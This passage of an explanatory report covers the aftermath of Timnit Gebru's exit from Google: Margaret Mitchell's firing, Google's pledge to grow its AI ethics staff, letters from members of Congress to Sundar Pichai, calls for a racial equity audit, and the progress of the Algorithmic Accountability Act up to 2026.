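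### Mitchell's dismissal

CTV News' *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase* reported that the team asked Google to guarantee that nobody who had spoken up for Gebru would suffer for it. The researchers wrote that Google often marginalized such people "without outright firing them". In January 2021 the company locked Mitchell out of its systems, and on 19 February, hours after Dean's apology, it fired her.

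Google said a review had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies. It accused Mitchell of taking "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". The company had said in January that security software had detected the transfers and automatically suspended her account.

Mitchell had used automated software to search her emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, according to Kahn (2021) in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. A person familiar with the case told Bloomberg that Mitchell was sending messages she and Gebru had exchanged about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other email addresses. Mitchell wrote on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing. When Google suspended her access, the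 Alphabet Workers Union, of which she was a member, said it was concerned about retaliation.

These accounts do not contradict each other much. Emails about discrimination at Google could easily contain other employees' private information, and many companies would discipline a manager for sending such material outside, whatever her reason. We don't know whether Google would have fired a manager who did the same thing but had not criticized its leaders, and the company has not published the evidence that would help answer this.

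### The promise of 200 researchers

The researchers wanted Google to maintain and strengthen their team. By the end of February the team had lost both its leads, and in April Hanna told Bloomberg that it was still "in a holding pattern". In May Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics staff to 200 researchers over the coming years, and that Pichai would increase the operating budget of a team that checks the company's code and products for discrimination (Mickle, 2021, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*). Tech Brew (2021) noted that Croak gave no timetable or funding details.

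The promise to double staff applied to Croak's whole organization of about 100 people, so Google could keep it without adding anyone to the original team of a dozen. Meredith Whittaker, an organizer of the 2018 walkout, said Google was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated".

Google's 2021 progress update describes Croak's organization as "growing to 200 experts" and as a merger of "dozens" of teams, so some of the growth may have come from moving existing employees. A year after the announcement, Google would not give Tech Brew figures on staff or funding. Croak said the company was still expanding its teams and investment, while Hanna said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." Without a headcount from Google, it is impossible to tell how much the organization grew.

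More staff would not have given the researchers more power over products either. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division, thought Google was "heading in the right direction", and said YouTube and some search teams actively asked for ethics reviews. But he said product teams did not have to request one, so the researchers had to persuade each team that their advice would improve its product.

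Hanna left Google on 2 February 2022 to become director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the team, left at the end of the month. *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) republishes both resignation letters, in which they praised their colleagues and blamed the company's leaders. Hanna wrote that Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. Baker wrote that responding to petitions and being open at staff meetings had become "perks" that Google no longer thought worth offering.

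## The letter from members of Congress to Sundar Pichai

On 16 December 2020, the day the Ethical AI team sent its demands, nine members of Congress published a letter to Pichai. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon led it, and Senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Cory Booker of New Jersey also signed. News reports named only these four. All nine were Democrats, according to a Washington Post story excerpted in Tadias Magazine's *Washington Post Follow-up on the Unfortunate Saga of Timnit Gebru & Google*.

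Gebru had recommended this kind of pressure in her email to Brain Women and Allies, citing the Congressional Black Caucus as an example. Clarke and Booker both belong to the caucus. It is unclear whether anyone on her team knew the lawmakers were writing, and The Business Standard reported the two letters as separate events.

### What the lawmakers asked

The signers cited MIT Technology Review's coverage. According to the magazine's summary, which alphabetworkers excerpted, they had three concerns: bias in large language models, the growing influence of companies over AI research, and Google's lack of diversity. They asked Pichai for a concrete plan on each, Google's current policy on reviewing research before publication, and details of its inquiry into Gebru's exit.

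The first concern came from the paper that Google had told Gebru to retract. The petition's organizers had asked why managers rejected it. The lawmakers also asked what Google was doing about the problem the paper described, a question Google could not answer by treating researchers better.

The second concern extended beyond Google's own staff. VentureBeat's *From whistleblower laws to unions*, published the same day, noted that Google employed more tenure-track AI academics than any other company. Google also funded university researchers. Rediet Abebe, who was about to join the Berkeley faculty, refused such money. She argued that one person might keep funding from affecting their findings, but that if many researchers take money from the same source, "in aggregate there's going to be an influence". Jasmine McNealy of the University of Florida, who had recently accepted Google funding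 for AI ethics research, doubted that public universities could afford to turn it down.

The publication review policy was probably the easiest of the signers' requests for Google to fulfill. It could also have helped settle the dispute over Dean's two-week rule.

Clarke had raised the third concern before. In May 2020 she was one of ten House Democrats who asked Google which diversity programs it had cut, after a report that it was scaling them back. A Google spokesperson called the suggestion "entirely false", according to *House Democrats press Google over report of scaled back diversity efforts*, from Rep. Joyce Beatty's office.

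The signers tied these concerns to national competition. They argued that for the United States to win the race in AI, its companies had to lead the world in innovation and also make sure that what they built reflected the nation's values. Technology companies often warn that regulation could make the country lose its lead. The signers' argument appeals to the same concern but treats fairness as part of leading. However, a company can agree with this argument without changing anything. Google, for example, had already promised in its AI Principles to avoid unfair bias.

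### What force the letter had

The nine members of Congress who signed the letter could not force Google to answer. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, but individual members cannot, and the nine wrote without one. Google faced a more pressing legal problem that day, a lawsuit by ten states alleging that it had colluded with Facebook to dominate online advertising. The states could use the courts to obtain internal documents.

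MIT Technology Review called the letter "an important signal" of how Congress was thinking about regulation. The signers' records support that reading. Clarke and Booker had sponsored a bill on biased algorithms in 2019, and Booker had also cosponsored a moratorium on federal use of facial recognition. Warren had raised questions about bias in lending, and Wyden had raised questions about the use of facial recognition at protests. Google had reason to expect these lawmakers to return to the subject.

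Members of Congress can also repeat a letter's questions in public. Representative Jerry McNerney had asked Facebook in writing how long it took to act on suspicious posts, and said the company failed to answer. He asked a Facebook executive at a hearing the next year, again without success. In March 2021, nearly two years after first raising the question, he asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who answered vaguely, but on the record, that it could take anywhere from seconds to days.

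No reply from Google to the December letter is known. The company may have answered privately, since it replied to other letters from Congress in the following months. In March 2021, Google answered Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee within two weeks, just before Pichai was due to testify there. That May, it wrote to six senators, including Wyden and Warren, who had both signed the December letter, about "bidstream" data, the information about web users that advertising exchanges send to potential bidders.

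Even when Google replies, the lawmaker may learn little. In November 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Pichai about the company's response to her letter on false and defamatory statements generated by Gemma, one of its language models. She wrote that the response "fails to meaningfully address the core issues I raised" (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

Clarke questioned Pichai on 25 March 2021, about five weeks after Google had ended its inquiry without disclosing the findings, but she did not mention Gebru. Pichai was testifying by video alongside the heads of Facebook and Twitter at a hearing on disinformation. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Disinformation Nation* (2023), Clarke used all but 23 seconds of her five minutes to discuss discrimination in targeted advertising, the subject of a bill she planned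 to introduce the following week. She asked Pichai about FLoC, a proposed Google system that would use machine learning to group people by the websites they visited, so that advertisers could target the groups. He replied that Google had not yet put it into use and that it would have to comply with the AI Principles.

Her choice made sense because the hearing was on another subject, but she passed up the chance to ask Pichai about Gebru's exit while he was testifying. Democrats controlled both chambers by then, so their committees could also have subpoenaed the inquiry's findings, but none appears to have done so.

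G. K. Butterfield, a North Carolina Democrat, raised diversity at the hearing. He said the Congressional Black Caucus had spent six years asking technology companies to diversify their workforces, and asked whether Pichai would oppose a law that made them report on it. Pichai pointed to the figures Google already published every year, but VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* noted that those reports did not break out the teams working on AI. If a law had required only company-wide numbers, Congress would therefore have learned little about the part of Google that Gebru had complained about.

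### The audit letters of June 2021

Booker and Wyden appealed to Google again on 1 June 2021. With Senators Mark Warner, Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, they asked its parent company, Alphabet, for a racial equity audit and urged it to use the results to make "the company and its products safer for Black people", according to Fox Business' *Sen. Booker, Dem lawmakers urge Google to conduct 'racial equity audit'*.

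The senators addressed the letter to Pichai, YouTube's chief executive Susan Wojcicki, and Google's marketing and legal chiefs. ITPro's *Senators ask Google to conduct racial equality audit* reported that their examples of bias included basic image searches that returned mostly similar-looking people, and a tool that identifies skin conditions but that Google had not trained on dark skin. They also cited Gebru's exit. Google did not immediately comment to The Hill, according to its article *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit*.

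Six days later, Representative Yvette Clarke, Representative Jan Schakowsky of Illinois and eight colleagues sent a matching letter from the House. Schakowsky, who chaired the subcommittee on consumer protection, was blunter than the senators. "The time for apologies is over", she said in *Clarke, Schakowsky and Colleagues Pen a Letter to Google*, published by Clarke's office. She added that Alphabet had gone "as far as to fire a researcher working to address bias in AI".

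These letters asked for one measure, a racial equity audit of the whole company, whereas the December letter had mainly asked for information about a paper and a personnel decision. Google had already promised such an audit of its AI organization in February, so the lawmakers were asking it to extend something it had accepted in principle. KPBS's *Senate Democrats Urge Google To Investigate Racial Bias In Its Tools* (2021) pointed out that Facebook and Airbnb had been through comparable audits.

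Clarke's office called for a "self-audit", but in the same press release Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color Of Change, called for an independent one and warned against a framework "developed by compromised consultants and corporate law firms". In December, Christina Colclough, who directs the Why Not Lab and advises governments on AI, had told VentureBeat that outsiders should be able to go into companies and check their algorithms for legal compliance, because Gebru's case showed that "self-regulation can't be trusted".

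Facebook's experience supports their doubts about voluntary audits. Auditors can't enforce their recommendations without a law or a regulator behind them. Facebook's civil rights auditors recommended in 2020 that the company systematically check its algorithms for bias, and by the following March it was still not doing so.

Google released a civil rights audit in March 2023, after pressure from several groups. The law firm WilmerHale examined the company's policies, products and workplace practices. The audit covered the whole company, so it was broader than the one Google had promised for its AI organization, but it was not an inquiry into Gebru's exit. Google had also hired the kind of firm that Robinson had warned against. A firm that depends on corporate clients is less free than a regulator to embarrass one, though that does not make the findings wrong.

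### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

The four known signers of the December letter have put more lasting effort into legislation. Clarke, Booker and Wyden introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to assess their algorithms for bias, in 2019, more than a year before Gebru's exit. After it failed to pass, they introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

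Under the 2025 version, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would require companies to assess the effects of automated systems that make or help make important decisions about people. These include decisions about jobs, housing, health care, education and finances, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports the bill. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 5511*, the House bill would require companies with more than $50 million in revenue to test their systems before and after launch and report to the FTC.

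Clarke bases her case for it on existing rights. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2025), she argued that Americans have the same civil liberties online as anywhere else, and that companies endanger them by leaving final decisions to biased AI systems. For instance, an employer may not reject applicants because of their race, and that rule should still apply when software does the rejecting. The applicant may never find out that the software treats groups differently. An assessment before launch could catch the problem before anyone has to prove harm in court.

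The bill would address only part of what the lawmakers raised in December 2020. A bank that used a language model to screen loan applicants would probably have to assess it, but the bill might not cover a model that helps a search engine interpret a query, because that model does not obviously make a decision about anyone. The bill also would not give researchers a right to publish. Companies would still do much of the testing themselves, so their employees could again find problems that managers would prefer not to hear about. But the company would owe a regulator a report, and managers who buried a finding would risk breaking the law, a risk Google's managers did not face when they stopped Gebru's paper.

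Wyden introduced the current Senate bill on 25 June 2025, with Warren and Booker among its sponsors. It was still before the Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). Clarke introduced the House version on 19 September 2025. LegiScan lists 31 sponsors, all Democrats, and the bill was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of August 2026. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

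The December letter seems to have done little to advance the bill. Its signers already supported the bill, which still has no Republican sponsor nearly six years later. The letter may have helped keep Democrats interested in the subject. In July 2026, Markey, who signed the 2021 audit letter, announced a package of AI bills that also targets biased algorithms (Stan, 2026, *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*).

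By then, much of the argument over AI in Washington was about other dangers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month dominated by the question of whether to slow development of the most advanced models. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump instead.
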